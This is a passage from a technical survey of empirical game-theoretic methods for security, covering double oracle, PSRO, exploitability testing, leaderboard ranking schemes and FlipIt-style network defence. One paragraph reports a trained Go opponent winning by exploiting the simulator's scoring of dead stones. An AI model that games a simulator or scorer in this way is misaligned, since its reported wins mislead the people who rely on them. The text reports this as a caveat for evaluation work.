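Double oracle ends at an equilibrium of the full game if the game has finitely many strategies, the payoffs in the table are exact, and both oracles return exact best responses. If the current mixtures are not an equilibrium of the full game, at least one side has a strategy outside its pool that does better against the other side's mixture than anything in the pool. Each such round therefore adds at least one new strategy, which can happen only finitely many times. The argument also works for general-sum games, as long as the solver finds an exact equilibrium of each table.

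However, a finite number of strategies can be enormous. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ prompt injections of 20 words. Double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games with far too many strategies to list. But Zhang and Sandholm (2024) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that it needs an exponential number of rounds in some games with very short descriptions.

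In the main example, each player picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1. If the numbers are equal, neither player scores. Otherwise the player with the larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick n − 1. But if the highest number in the opponent's mixture is 10, the best response is never above 11, because a higher number gives up the chance of a two-point win. Each round of double oracle therefore raises the highest number in the pools by at most one. If the players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, a game with about a million numbers takes only 20 steps to play, but double oracle would need at least 350,000 rounds on average to reach the equilibrium from a random start.

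Something similar could happen in security if the most profitable attack were always one that the current defence just fails to catch. Each side would then keep making small changes when a single large one would have been enough.

The equilibrium in this game uses a single strategy per side, so a simple solution doesn't imply a short search. Nor does a complex solution require a long search if an approximation is enough. In a game where one player has to guess the other's string of binary digits, an exact equilibrium mixes every possible string, but exploitability falls roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the search finds a good approximation quickly.

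The results are weaker for games that branch like a tree, such as poker. Zhang and Sandholm had to assume that double oracle starts from unhelpful strategies and makes the least helpful choice whenever equilibria tie, and in one case whenever best responses tie too. The result for that case no longer holds if the algorithm adds only responses that improve the payoff by some minimum amount. Extensive-form double oracle avoids the problem by adding individual moves to a restricted game tree, which lets it combine moves from different strategies. It needs at most a polynomial number of rounds in the size of the full tree, but that tree would be huge for a long conversation with a language model.

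### Regret can rise along the way

Most analysts run out of budget before double oracle finishes, and the guarantee doesn't cover the mixtures they have at that point. Wellman and colleagues illustrate the danger with a symmetric four-strategy game. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
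| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose the analyst adds the strategies in numerical order. With only strategy 1, both players use it and get 1. A player who switched to strategy 4 would get 4, so the full-game regret is 3. Once strategy 2 is added, both players use it and get 2, but switching to strategy 4 would get a player 6, so the regret rises to 4. With strategy 3 added, both players get 3 and a switch to strategy 4 would get a player 8, so the regret rises to 5. The regret falls to zero only when strategy 4 is added.

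Double oracle would not follow this order. It would add strategy 4 immediately, as the best response to strategy 1, and the search would end. But in other games, double oracle can increase regret. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by one point, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by two points, and all other pairs draw. When both sides have only strategy 1, each side's regret is 1. Double oracle then adds strategy 2, both sides switch to it completely, and each side's regret rises to 2. In a version with nine strategies, regret rose in every round except the last.

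Their anytime double oracle, the exact form of Anytime PSRO, instead plays each pool's least exploitable mixture. After strategy 2 goes in, it plays strategy 1 with probability 2/3 and strategy 2 with probability 1/3. Strategies 2 and 3 then both win by 2/3 of a point on average, so the regret falls from 1 to 2/3. (The paper adds the two sides' regrets, so its figures are twice these.)

If the algorithm finds each of these mixtures only to within ε, the sum of the regrets can rise by up to 2ε per round. Anytime PSRO has no such guarantee, but its exploitability rarely rose in the tests. In a game about climbing hills, ordinary PSRO took about five million episodes to become as hard to exploit as the random strategies it had started with. Anytime PSRO was less exploitable throughout. A later version, *Self-Play PSRO* (2022), also adds a second strategy to each pool in every round. This strategy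 is an average over the course of its training.

When several best responses tie, anytime double oracle must choose one that isn't already in the pool, or it can get stuck while still highly exploitable. Ordinary double oracle doesn't have this weakness. McAleer and colleagues warn that a trained oracle may have trouble finding new best responses. With either version, it makes sense to save the mixtures from every round and test them all before choosing which to deploy, since the latest may not be the best.

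### When the best response is learned

That test requires a best response, which in most security work is a trained agent. Suppose the analyst trains an attack b against the defender's mixture y, and b gains g = U(b, y) − U(x, y) over the attacker's current mixture x. The attacker's true regret r is the gain from the best attack in the full game, which does at least as well as b, so g can't exceed r. A small g may mean that the defence is strong or that the training was poor.

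If the analyst knows that b is within ε of the best response, there is also an upper limit:

- max over a of U(a, y) ≤ U(b, y) + ε, by the assumption about b.
- Subtracting U(x, y) from both sides gives r ≤ g + ε.

The same argument applies to the defender. If neither side's trained response gains more than g, and both responses are within ε of the best possible, exploitability is at most g + ε. If g is calculated from simulated payoffs that may each be off by e, the limit becomes g + ε + 2e. In the earlier example, a new attacker raised the success rate from 30 to 33 percent. If the best possible attacker would do at most 5 points better than the new one, the attacker's regret is between 3 and 8 points, ignoring sampling error.

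In a large game nobody knows ε. Bighashdel and colleagues note that PSRO with a Nash target still converges in a finite game if training has some chance of finding a profitable deviation whenever one exists, but this may take far more rounds than anyone can run. Oliehoek and colleagues introduced the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" in 2019 for a profile that the available searches have failed to improve on. This term describes what PSRO usually produces more accurately than "Nash equilibrium" does.

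A weak search also undermines the stopping rule from the previous section. Suppose both searches return only strategies already in the company's two-by-two table. The two bounds on the game's value are then both 34 percent, so the loop stops with an apparent gap of zero, even though the missing A3 would succeed 49 percent of the time.

### Testing the learned attacker

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how much of an agent's true exploitability a trained opponent can find. They froze the agent and trained an opponent against it, combining neural networks with a search over future moves. The opponent could use the agent's strategy to estimate which hidden cards the agent held. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, two small games where exploitability can be calculated exactly, the neural-network version found between 86 and 97 percent of it.

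They also tried it on a much larger form of Texas hold'em, against three very simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate by hand. The table compares it with local best response, an older method that looks only a short way ahead and relies on a poker rule written by people. The figures are percentages of the true exploitability.

| Strategy under test | Trained opponent | Local best response |
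|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 100 | 99.7 |
| Always call | 69 | 99.1 |
| Random | 98.9 | 64.6 |

The trained opponent missed nearly a third of what it could have won against one of the simplest strategies, always calling. High accuracy in small games therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy in larger ones. Because each method did badly where the other did well, and both results are lower bounds, an analyst can run several kinds of attack search and keep the highest result.

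The trained opponent did worse in chess. Timbers and colleagues trained a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, and tested copies saved at different stages of training. The opponent learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 training steps but none saved after 100,000 or more. These later copies were not especially strong, since even with its full search the chess agent couldn't beat the program Stockfish above level 5. The researchers believe the opponent failed because it never won a game by chance, so it had no reward to learn from. A trained attacker could fail in the same way against a defence that blocks every early attempt, even if a more skilled attacker could easily beat that defence.

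In Go, by contrast, the agent won every game against two established Go programs, yet the trained opponent learned to beat it reliably. The opponent exploited how the simulator scores a finished board. It played until the board was nearly full, and then both players passed in a position that the agent wrongly judged to be a win. Human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the agent the game. An analyst who finds a successful attack should therefore check that it would work outside the simulator.

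A strong opponent doesn't necessarily expose a player's weaknesses. In Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium player won only about 30 percent of what it could have won from a badly trained agent, because an equilibrium strategy plays safely and doesn't adapt to the other player's mistakes. Testing a defence against the attacker's equilibrium mixture can likewise miss weaknesses that an attacker trained specifically against that defence could find.

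This training takes a lot of computation. In the chess and Go experiments it took a day on 68 of Google's specialised AI processors. In Leduc poker, the learned method took 150 seconds and the exact calculation took 30 millionths of a second. It is still useful to know how much training an attacker needs, because a defence that fails after an hour of training is worse than one that fails after a month, even if both eventually fail completely. The Go agent lost however long it searched before each move, but longer searches made the exploit much slower to learn.

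Some methods train a strategy directly to reduce its estimated exploitability. *ApproxED* (2023) does this for games with continuous choices, using learned best responses, and it outperformed earlier methods. But if the learned response is weak, training could lower the estimate without making the strategy any less exploitable.

### Comparing ways of finding strategies

Researchers often compare training targets by running PSRO with each and plotting how regret falls. In many early comparisons, including Lanctot and colleagues' original PSRO tests, they used each method's training target as its final mixture too. They measured double oracle by the regret of its Nash mixture, for example, and fictitious play by that of its uniform mixture. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, show how misleading this is with a symmetric zero-sum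 game of three strategies. These are the payoffs to the row player:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Both methods start with strategy 1. The next table gives one side's full-game regret in each round. (The paper adds both sides, so its figures are twice as large.)

| Round | Double oracle, Nash mixture | Fictitious play, uniform mixture | Fictitious play, Nash mixture |
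|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.37 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.03 | 0 |

In round 2 both methods have added strategy 3, so their pools are identical, but fictitious play looks better because of how it mixes the strategies. In round 3 fictitious play adds strategy 3 again, and its uniform regret falls even though it has found nothing new. Double oracle, by then, has found strategy 2 and solved the game. In round 4 fictitious play also finds strategy 2, but its uniform mixture still has a regret of about 1 because it keeps playing the other two strategies.

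Wang and colleagues therefore recommend applying one common solver to every pool. Where the least exploitable mixture takes too much computation to find, they suggest trying several solvers on all the pools and using the one that gives the lowest regret overall. In Leduc poker, projected replicator dynamics seemed far better than double oracle when each method had its own solver. The two methods differed little when both used a Nash solver. When both used the projected replicator dynamics solver, which gave lower regrets, the projected replicator dynamics method had a small but consistent advantage. An analyst choosing a defence to deploy today can still compare the mixtures that the methods output, since the common solver is meant for judging which method finds better strategies.

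Even with a shared solver, the measured regret depends on which deviations the analyst tries. A popular shortcut is to put all the methods' strategies into one table and calculate regrets within it. This again gives only a lower bound on regret in the full game, and the bound may be tighter for one method than for another. In one poker test, fictitious play had less regret than its rival in the combined table but more in the full game. If two teams each train a defence and test it against both teams' attacks, one defence may score better only because neither team's attackers have found its weaknesses.

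### More than one equilibrium

A general-sum game can have several equilibria, and the defender can lose more in some than in others, so finding one isn't enough to know the risk. In the following invented example, each cell gives the defender's loss and then the attacker's gain.

| | Simple attack | Advanced attack |
|---|---|---|
| Light defence | 10, 10 | 60, 8 |
| Heavy defence | 15, 0 | 40, 4 |

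The advanced attack is expensive, so the attacker uses it only if the heavy defence is there to stop the simple one. The heavy defence disrupts legitimate work, so the defender uses it only against the advanced attack. Light defence against the simple attack is an equilibrium, and so is heavy defence against the advanced attack. The defender loses 10 in one and 40 in the other. (There is also a mixed equilibrium in which it loses 20.)

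If double oracle starts with the heavy defence and the advanced attack, neither side has a better response, so the search stops at a loss of 40 for the company. This is an equilibrium of the full game, as guaranteed. But the analyst would not learn that the company could expect to lose only 10 if it could commit publicly to the light defence.

Wellman and colleagues say that analysts may want to cover a varied set of equilibria in such games. A simple way to look for them is to start the search from several different pairs of strategies. Another is to change what the new strategies maximise. They cite Wang and Wellman (2024), who steered the search towards equilibria with particular qualities by rewarding more than a player's own payoff.

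### Learning from logs without a simulator

Sometimes an analyst has only records of past encounters and no simulator. Suppose a company has logged thousands of A1 attacks against D2 and nothing else. It can accurately estimate that A1 succeeds 50 percent of the time, but it can't tell whether this pair is an equilibrium, because that depends on how A2 would do against D2 and how D1 would do against A1. Verifying an equilibrium requires data on the equilibrium itself and on every change that one side could make alone, and such data is rarely available for a large game.

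Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for mixtures that are likely to have low regret, given the data. Their method, COffeE-PSRO, works as follows:

1. Train several neural networks on the logs to predict how the game unfolds and what each player earns. Their average prediction replaces the simulator. Their largest disagreement about a reward, ρ, measures how uncertain the prediction is.
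2. Train each new strategy against the current target, but subtract λρ from the reward at every step. The constant λ sets how strongly the method avoids unfamiliar situations.
3. In a fraction α of the training episodes, play against an opponent who acts at random, and reward the strategy only for keeping ρ low. This favours strategies for which the data can predict the effect of an opponent's deviations. Reduce α to zero over the rounds.
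4. Choose the next target with a form of replicator dynamics that uses the highest and lowest payoffs predicted by any of the networks. It favours mixtures whose regret would be low even if the predictions turned out badly.

They tested COffeE-PSRO on a bargaining game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a set of items. Each player privately knows how much it values each item, and both get nothing if they fail to agree within ten turns. The logs contained 500, 1,000 or 2,000 games, played either at random or by a mixture of five equilibrium strategies. They compared it with offline equilibrium finding (OEF), which also learns a model of the game but doesn't penalise uncertainty, and with a version of OEF that partly imitates the players in the logs. The table gives average regret in the real game over ten trials, with the same final solver used for every method.

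| Logged games | COffeE-PSRO | OEF | OEF with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, random | 3.98 | 4.88 | 3.79 |
| 1,000, random | 2.12 | 3.68 | 2.92 |
| 2,000, random | 1.40 | 2.79 | 2.65 |
| 500, equilibrium | 1.96 | 2.11 | 2.65 |
| 1,000, equilibrium | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.98 |
| 2,000, equilibrium | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.82 |

COffeE-PSRO had the lowest regret in four of the six settings, though its lead with 500 equilibrium games could be due to chance. With 500 random games, there was too little data to train the networks to identify familiar situations, and simple imitation did slightly better. Imitation did worst on all three sets of equilibrium games, even though the players in them were good. This can happen because a mixture of several equilibria in a general-sum game need not be an equilibrium.

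Stronger penalties didn't always reduce regret. With α = 0.2 and 1,000 random games, regret was 2.26 at λ = 2, 2.12 at λ = 4 and 3.75 at λ = 6. Stronger penalties made the predicted payoffs more accurate but also kept the method away from valuable strategies. Nguyen and Wellman tuned these settings on the random games and used them for all the other logs. They acknowledge that the settings may not suit other games.

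Penalising uncertainty is a questionable choice for the attacker in a security game. An attacker trained this way will tend to stay close to the attacks already in the logs, while a real attacker has good reason to try new ones. The penalty makes sense for a defender, who should be wary of a defence for which the logs contain little evidence.

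## Ranking attackers and defenders from the payoff table

A company may want to rank attacks and defences as well as find an equilibrium, for instance to decide which defence to keep developing or which attack to study first. The common ranking scores differ mainly in their assumptions about the opponent.

### Averages and worst cases

Public leaderboards, including those of the CAGE network-defence competitions, usually rank entries by some kind of average. An average treats every strategy on the other side as equally likely. In the company's original two-by-two table, attacks succeed on average 40 percent of the time against D1 and 30 percent against D2, so D2 ranks first. Suppose the test set also contains two reworded copies of A1 that work exactly as well as the original.

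| | A1 | Copy | Copy | A2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 25 | 70 |
| D2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

D1 now ranks first, although neither defence has changed and the attacker can do nothing new. The equilibrium value is still 34 percent. The attacker can split A1's probability of 0.6 among the three versions in any way, and the defender still plays D1 with probability 0.4.

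Duplicates easily get into a test set by accident, since a large collection of jailbreaks may contain only a few distinct ideas. People can also add them on purpose. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out this weakness in Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that compares language models on prompts from the public. Anyone can submit a prompt any number of times, so somebody could raise a model's score by submitting many similar prompts that it answers well. A vendor could likewise raise its filter's score on a security benchmark by submitting many similar attacks that the filter blocks.

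The average is the right score if the test set is representative of future attacks and attackers won't respond to the choice of defence. If three quarters of real attacks are versions of A1, then 25 and 40 percent are good forecasts.

A defence's worst case is the success rate of the best attack against it, and copies don't change this rate. The measure suits a company that can run only one defence and expects attackers to find out which. However, it depends on a single cell per defence, and in a large, noisy table the highest measured rate tends to be too high because the attacker was probably lucky in that cell. Wellman and colleagues also point out that, outside zero-sum games, a worst-case assumption ignores what the opponent wants.

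### Elo ratings and cycles

Elo ratings come from chess. Each player has one number, r, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result of a match:

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

After each match, the winner gains points and the loser loses them, and the change is larger if the result was unexpected. An analyst can apply this method to security by treating each attempted attack as a match between the attack and the defence.

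Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, prove that the ratings settle where each player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, if every pair plays equally often. Elo is therefore close to an average on a different scale, and copies distort it in the same way. Fitted to the two-by-two table, it puts D2 about 78 points above D1 and predicts these success rates:

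| Pair | Actual | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A1 against D1 | 10 | 35 |
| A2 against D1 | 70 | 45 |
| A1 against D2 | 50 | 25 |
| A2 against D2 | 10 | 35 |

The predictions have the right averages, but in them A2 comes out above A1 against D2, where A1 actually succeeds five times as often. No other ratings would fix this, because with one number per strategy the attacks have the same order against every defence.

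The cause is the table's cycle, in which each attack beats one defence and loses to the other. In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest case, each move beats one other and loses to one other, so all three get the same Elo rating and Elo predicts even odds for matches whose results are certain. Balduzzi and colleagues show that ratings can reproduce a set of win rates exactly only if, for any three players A, B and C, the log odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to zero. If each of the three wins 70 percent of its matches against the next, the sum is 3 × ln(0.7/0.3), or about 2.5.

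Cycles occur among real Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70 percent of the time, the second won all its games against the program Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60 percent of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Multidimensional Elo, which gives each player two extra numbers, u and v, and adds u_i v_j − v_i u_j to the log odds of i beating j, predicted all three correctly. But it is more a tool for predicting matches than for ranking players, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that people can still manipulate its ratings by adding copies of a player.

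Cycles may matter less among strong strategies. Wellman and colleagues describe a study of popular two-player games in which cycles became less pronounced as play approached equilibrium. A single ranking would be most reliable for the strongest attacks and defences if they follow the same pattern, but board games are weak evidence that they do.

### Regret against equilibrium play

Equilibrium regret measures how a strategy does against a competent opponent, one that plays its side's equilibrium mixture. It is the best payoff available against that mixture minus the strategy's own payoff against it. The 2007 study of the supply-chain tournament introduced this measure as NE-regret.

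The figures below come from the three-by-three table in the double oracle example, where the defender plays D2 with probability 0.2 and D3 with probability 0.8, and the attacker plays A1 and A2 with equal probability. They are attack success rates, except for regret, which is in percentage points. An attack's worst case is its success rate against the defence that stops it most often.

| Strategy | Average | Worst case | Against equilibrium | Regret |
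|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 45 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| D2 | 35 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| D3 | 27 | 35 | 30 | 0 |
| A1 | 28 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| A2 | 38 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| A3 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 5 |

A3 has the best average and the best worst case of the three attacks, but it is the only one with any regret. Its average depends heavily on D1, which a competent defender would no longer run. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, defend equilibrium regret by arguing that results against obviously flawed opponents should count for less because those opponents are less likely to turn up. They add that an analyst who expects opponents with a particular flaw should measure regret against a model of those opponents. A company might do this if it knows that many of its attackers just copy old jailbreaks.

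Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which scores each strategy by its average payoff against the equilibrium mixture. It ranks strategies in the same order as equilibrium regret. If a zero-sum game has several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads probability most evenly, called the maximum-entropy equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues applied the same idea to published scores of 20 players on 54 Atari video games, with one side choosing a player and the other choosing the games hardest for it. The human player tied for first with the best programs. They concluded that programs had seemed better than humans because the benchmark contained too many games that suited programs.

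### Ties and sensitivity to the pool

D2 and D3 tie because every strategy in an equilibrium's support earns the same payoff against the opponent's mixture, so all of them have zero regret. But when each is run alone, D2 concedes 50 percent to its worst attack and D3 concedes only 35 percent.

Adding the earlier D4, which concedes 10 percent to A1 and A2 but 90 percent to A3, makes the problem more obvious. The equilibrium value falls from 30 to 28.8 percent, and the defender uses D4 about 6 percent of the time. D4 therefore ties for first place on equilibrium regret, although an attacker who knew it was running could choose A3 and succeed 90 percent of the time. Equilibrium regret is good for finding defences worth including in a mixture, but a company that can run only one defence should compare their worst cases.

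D4 also brings A3 into the attacker's mixture, so A3's regret falls from 5 points to zero even though A3 hasn't changed. Scores from different pools are therefore not comparable. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the pool and that the method can't detect a difference between two defences if no attack in the pool exploits it.

Even within one pool, a small change in the payoffs can change the ranking a lot. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three strategies in a cycle, where the first gradually gains an advantage. All three tie until the first no longer loses to the third. The mixture then consists entirely of the first strategy, and the second falls from a tie for first place to a score equivalent to winning only about 18 percent of its matches. Sampling noise could cause the same jump, so it makes sense to recompute the ranking on bootstrap samples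 before relying on it.

Noise also weakens the protection against copies, which is exact only if the copies have identical payoffs in the table. Suppose the analyst runs A1 and its two copies 100 times each against D2, and each has a true success rate of 50 percent. The highest measured rate will average about 54 percent, and the solver will favour whichever version scored highest by chance. The analyst can prevent this by pooling the runs of known copies.

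*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that Nash averaging may judge agents on only a few tasks despite a wealth of data, and that because it ignores copies of a task, it can't give important tasks more weight. In a security table, the analyst can address the second objection by scoring attacks by the damage they do. The paper instead treats each task as a vote that ranks the agents. In the two-by-two table, A1 would count as a vote for D1 and A2 as a vote for D2, and adding two copies of A1 would make the result three votes to one. That is useful if the number of copies reflects how common an attack is. But, as Marris and colleagues note, voting discards the size of the differences in payoff.

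### α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, object to basing rankings on Nash equilibria at all. In general-sum games equilibria are hard to compute, there may be several, and players who keep adapting need not end up at any of them. α-Rank scores strategies by how much they are used while the adaptation continues. In a security game it works like this:

1. Start with a population of attackers who all use one attack and a population of defenders who all use one defence.
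2. Occasionally let one individual try a different strategy at random. If the new strategy does better against the other population, it will probably spread through its own. A parameter, α, sets how strongly the payoff difference affects this.
3. Calculate the share of time that each population spends on each strategy in the long run, and rank the strategies by it.
4. Repeat with higher values of α until the ranking stops changing.

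In the two-by-two table with a high α, the populations go round the cycle forever and spend equal time at each stage, so D1 and D2 both score 50 percent. In the three-by-three table, D3 scores 40 percent, D2 38 and D1 22, while A2 scores 47, A1 33 and A3 20. D1 and A3 are the weakest, as they are under equilibrium regret, but these scores also separate the strategies that tie under regret.

The calculation runs in time polynomial in the number of attacker-defender pairs, and the ranking is unique. But at a high α, a strategy that does one point better spreads as surely as one that does 60 points better, so the ranking doesn't reflect the size of the advantage. Duplicating a strategy can also change the ranking. Adding two copies of A1 to the two-by-two table makes attackers who are using A2 three times as likely to happen to try a version of A1. The populations then spend less time with D2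 facing A2, and D1's score rises from 50 to 60 percent.

### Several equilibria and clone-invariant ratings

In a general-sum game, equilibrium regret can rank the same defences in opposite orders, depending on which equilibrium is used. In the earlier example of a light and a heavy defence, the heavy one has a regret of 5 at the equilibrium with the simple attack, and the light one has a regret of 20 at the equilibrium with the advanced attack. The maximum-entropy rule selects the mixed equilibrium, which avoids the contradiction but leaves the defences tied, because both have zero regret there.

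In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) identify another weakness of the maximum-entropy rule in general-sum games. Ordinary entropy counts every copy of a strategy as a separate strategy. A common way to select one equilibrium starts from the uniform mixture and moves gradually towards an equilibrium. With two extra copies of A1, the uniform mixture gives A1 and its copies 75 percent of the probability instead of 50, which may lead to a different equilibrium. They propose affinity entropy, which treats similar strategies as one.

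They also simulated developers trying to top a leaderboard. Each new model had to get the highest rating so far on prompts that tested several skills. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in the skill the prompts tested most, while equilibrium ratings preserved a wider range of skills. A developer who tries to improve a defence's average score across attacks has the same incentive to work on the most heavily represented attack.

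Marris and colleagues avoid choosing an equilibrium. Their deviation ratings are the first clone-invariant ratings for general-sum games with any number of players. They use a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over attacker-defender pairs from which neither side would gain by committing to a single strategy in advance. A strategy's deviation gain is the average change in payoff if its side always played it while the other side carried on as before. The method has three steps:

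1. Find the distribution over pairs that makes the largest deviation gain of any strategy, on either side, as small as possible. This is a linear program.
2. Make that gain the rating of every strategy that limits the solution.
3. Hold those ratings fixed and repeat for the remaining strategies.

A copy has the same deviation gain as the original, so adding one can't change which gain is largest. Ratings are never above zero, and higher is better. In the three-by-three table, D1 gets −10, A3 gets −5 and the rest get zero. These ratings are the equilibrium regrets with the sign reversed.

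In the light-and-heavy game, the method rates the heavy defence at −3.3 and the light defence at −6.7. The heavy defence ranks first even though the company would lose least by publicly committing to the light one. The distribution behind these ratings pairs the light defence with the simple attack two thirds of the time and the heavy defence with the advanced attack the rest, which would require opponents to coordinate unrealistically. The method's first step also compares the attacker's gains with the defender's, so the ratings depend on the units. Multiplying all the attacker's payoffs by ten leaves its incentives unchanged, but the two defences then tie at −4. This is a serious drawback when one side's payoff is measured in stolen records and the other's in hours of lost service.

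### Ranking training methods

A developer may want to know which training method produces better defences, and not just which trained defence is best. The same method can produce very different agents from different random seeds. Li and Wellman therefore make the methods themselves the strategies in a table:

1. Train several agents with each method, using a different seed for each.
2. For each method, draw the same number of agents at random with replacement. Let the method play an even mixture of them.
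3. Simulate the methods against each other and fill in the table.
4. Calculate a score for each method, such as its average or its equilibrium regret.
5. Repeat from the second step, reusing old simulations, and report how much the scores vary.

If one of five trained attackers is much stronger than the others, about a third of the draws will leave it out, and the wide spread of scores will show how much the method depends on luck. Li and Wellman tested the framework on negotiation games, where agents generally did better when they could search ahead during play. They too use the maximum-entropy equilibrium, which they concede isn't always unique outside zero-sum games, though it narrows the choice considerably.

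### A ranking of network defences

*MANET-Rank* (Hutchins, Aniello et al., 2024) applies EGTA to mobile ad hoc networks, in which devices relay each other's messages without fixed equipment. The framework ranks protocols that defend against compromised devices dropping messages they should forward. Hutchins's *An Investigation of Defence Protocols For the Mitigation of Grey Hole Attacks* presents a similar framework, FANET-Rank, for networks of drones. In a grey hole attack, a drone drops only some messages, with varying intensity and timing, and the losses are easy to confuse with those caused by the drones' movement.

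Averaging over attacks would be a poor way to score these protocols. The attacker can choose how many messages to drop, so if the test set had many versions of heavy dropping, the average would favour a protocol that catches heavy dropping but misses subtle dropping. The extra versions would affect an equilibrium ranking only if the attacker had a reason to use them.

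## Network defence studies with hand-written strategies

In the first security studies to use EGTA, researchers wrote the strategies by hand instead of training agents. These strategies were heuristics, which are simple rules with a few adjustable numbers. For example, "reset a server after n probes" is a heuristic, and each value of n makes it a different strategy. A few rules with several settings each give a payoff table small enough to simulate every entry.

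In 2010, Duong, LeFevre and Wellman carried out the first such study, of attackers who want to uncover private facts about people in a published database. Attackers can do this more easily by pooling what they already know, but a secret may be worth less if other attackers have it too. The publisher needs to predict how much attackers will share before deciding how far to degrade the data. In 2013, Wellman, Kim and Duong studied whether the operators of a network would follow a security protocol or leave the effort to others. They simulated a network of 4,956 nodes and approximated it as a six-player game, in which each player stood for many nodes of the same kind. At equilibrium, some operators did not comply, but usually enough did to deter attacks.

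In later studies, one attacker and one defender competed for control of a system. The simplest model of that contest is the game FlipIt, which researchers can partly solve with formulas.

### The FlipIt game

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models break-ins that the victim doesn't notice as a game in which two players compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can move at any time to take control of the resource, and a player finds out who had control only by moving. For example, the attacker might move by breaking in and the defender by changing a password. A player's payoff is the fraction of time it has control minus a fixed penalty per move multiplied by its average rate of moves.

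Suppose both sides move at regular intervals, each starting at a random moment. The attacker moves a times a day, the defender moves d times a day, and each attacker move costs as much as c days of control are worth. If the attacker moves less often than the defender, each break-in lasts until the defender's next move, which is half the defender's interval on average, or 1/(2d) days. The attacker's payoff is therefore:

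a × (1/(2d) − c)

If d is greater than 1/(2c), the attacker loses on every move, and moving faster than the defender doesn't help. If each break-in subtracts half a day of control from the attacker's payoff, the defender can drive the attacker away by moving slightly more than once a day. The defender's payoff is then about 0.95 if each of its moves subtracts a twentieth of a day.

This is not a Nash equilibrium, because once the attacker has dropped out, the defender can reduce its costs by moving less often. At the Nash equilibrium, the defender moves once a day and the attacker once every ten days. The attacker has control 5 percent of the time, which exactly offsets the cost of its moves, and the defender's payoff is 0.9. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, the player with the higher move cost always gets zero at equilibrium. If both players' moves cost the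 same, both get zero.

Moving at regular intervals is a poor defence against an attacker that learns, on each break-in, when the defender last moved. That attacker can break in just after each password change and keep control for nearly the whole interval. To deter it, the defender in the example would have to move more than twice a day. The defender can instead wait a random, exponentially distributed time between moves, so that the time of the last move doesn't help the attacker predict the next. The attacker's best strategy is then to move at regular intervals and ignore what it has learned.

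The practical advice from FlipIt is to make defensive moves take few resources, for instance by running services on virtual machines that the defender can replace quickly. Van Dijk and colleagues left open what happens when both players adapt, and realistic details make the game harder to solve. Jones, Outkin and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD*, added some of those details and still proved that one defender strategy drives a rational attacker out of the game. Wellman's group at Michigan used simulation instead.

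### Moving-target defence

A moving-target defence keeps changing a system so that the attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. Wellman and Prakash analysed six versions of such a defence in their 2014 report and 43 in their fuller 2015 study. In the 2015 simulation, an attacker and a defender compete for ten servers over 1,000 time steps.

The attacker's only action is to probe a server. A successful probe gives the attacker control of the server, and a failed one makes the next more likely to succeed. The defender's only action is to reimage a server, which returns it to the defender and erases the attacker's progress but takes it offline for seven steps. The attacker always knows which servers it controls but can't tell when the defender reimages one of the others, so it may overestimate its progress on that server. The defender detects each probe of a running server with a fixed probability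 but can't tell whether the probe succeeded.

The payoffs depend on what each side wants. A "control" attacker benefits only from servers it controls, while a "disrupting" attacker also benefits from servers that are offline. A defender may care only about keeping the attacker out (confidentiality) or may need its servers running (availability). Each side earns little until the share of servers in its desired state reaches a threshold. Each probe also reduces the attacker's payoff.

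Prakash and Wellman wrote 12 attacker and 20 defender strategies, including one on each side that does nothing. Some attackers probe at intervals, choosing either a random server or the one they have probed most. Others probe only while they control less than a certain share of the servers. Some defenders reimage at intervals, and others when they estimate that they have lost too many servers. One defender rule reimages a server after detecting a certain number of probes, and also when the probes stop for a while, since that may mean the attacker already controls it.

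For each version of the environment, they simulated each of the 240 pairs repeatedly and solved the table with Gambit, a software package for finding equilibria. Most versions had several equilibria, which fell into four groups.

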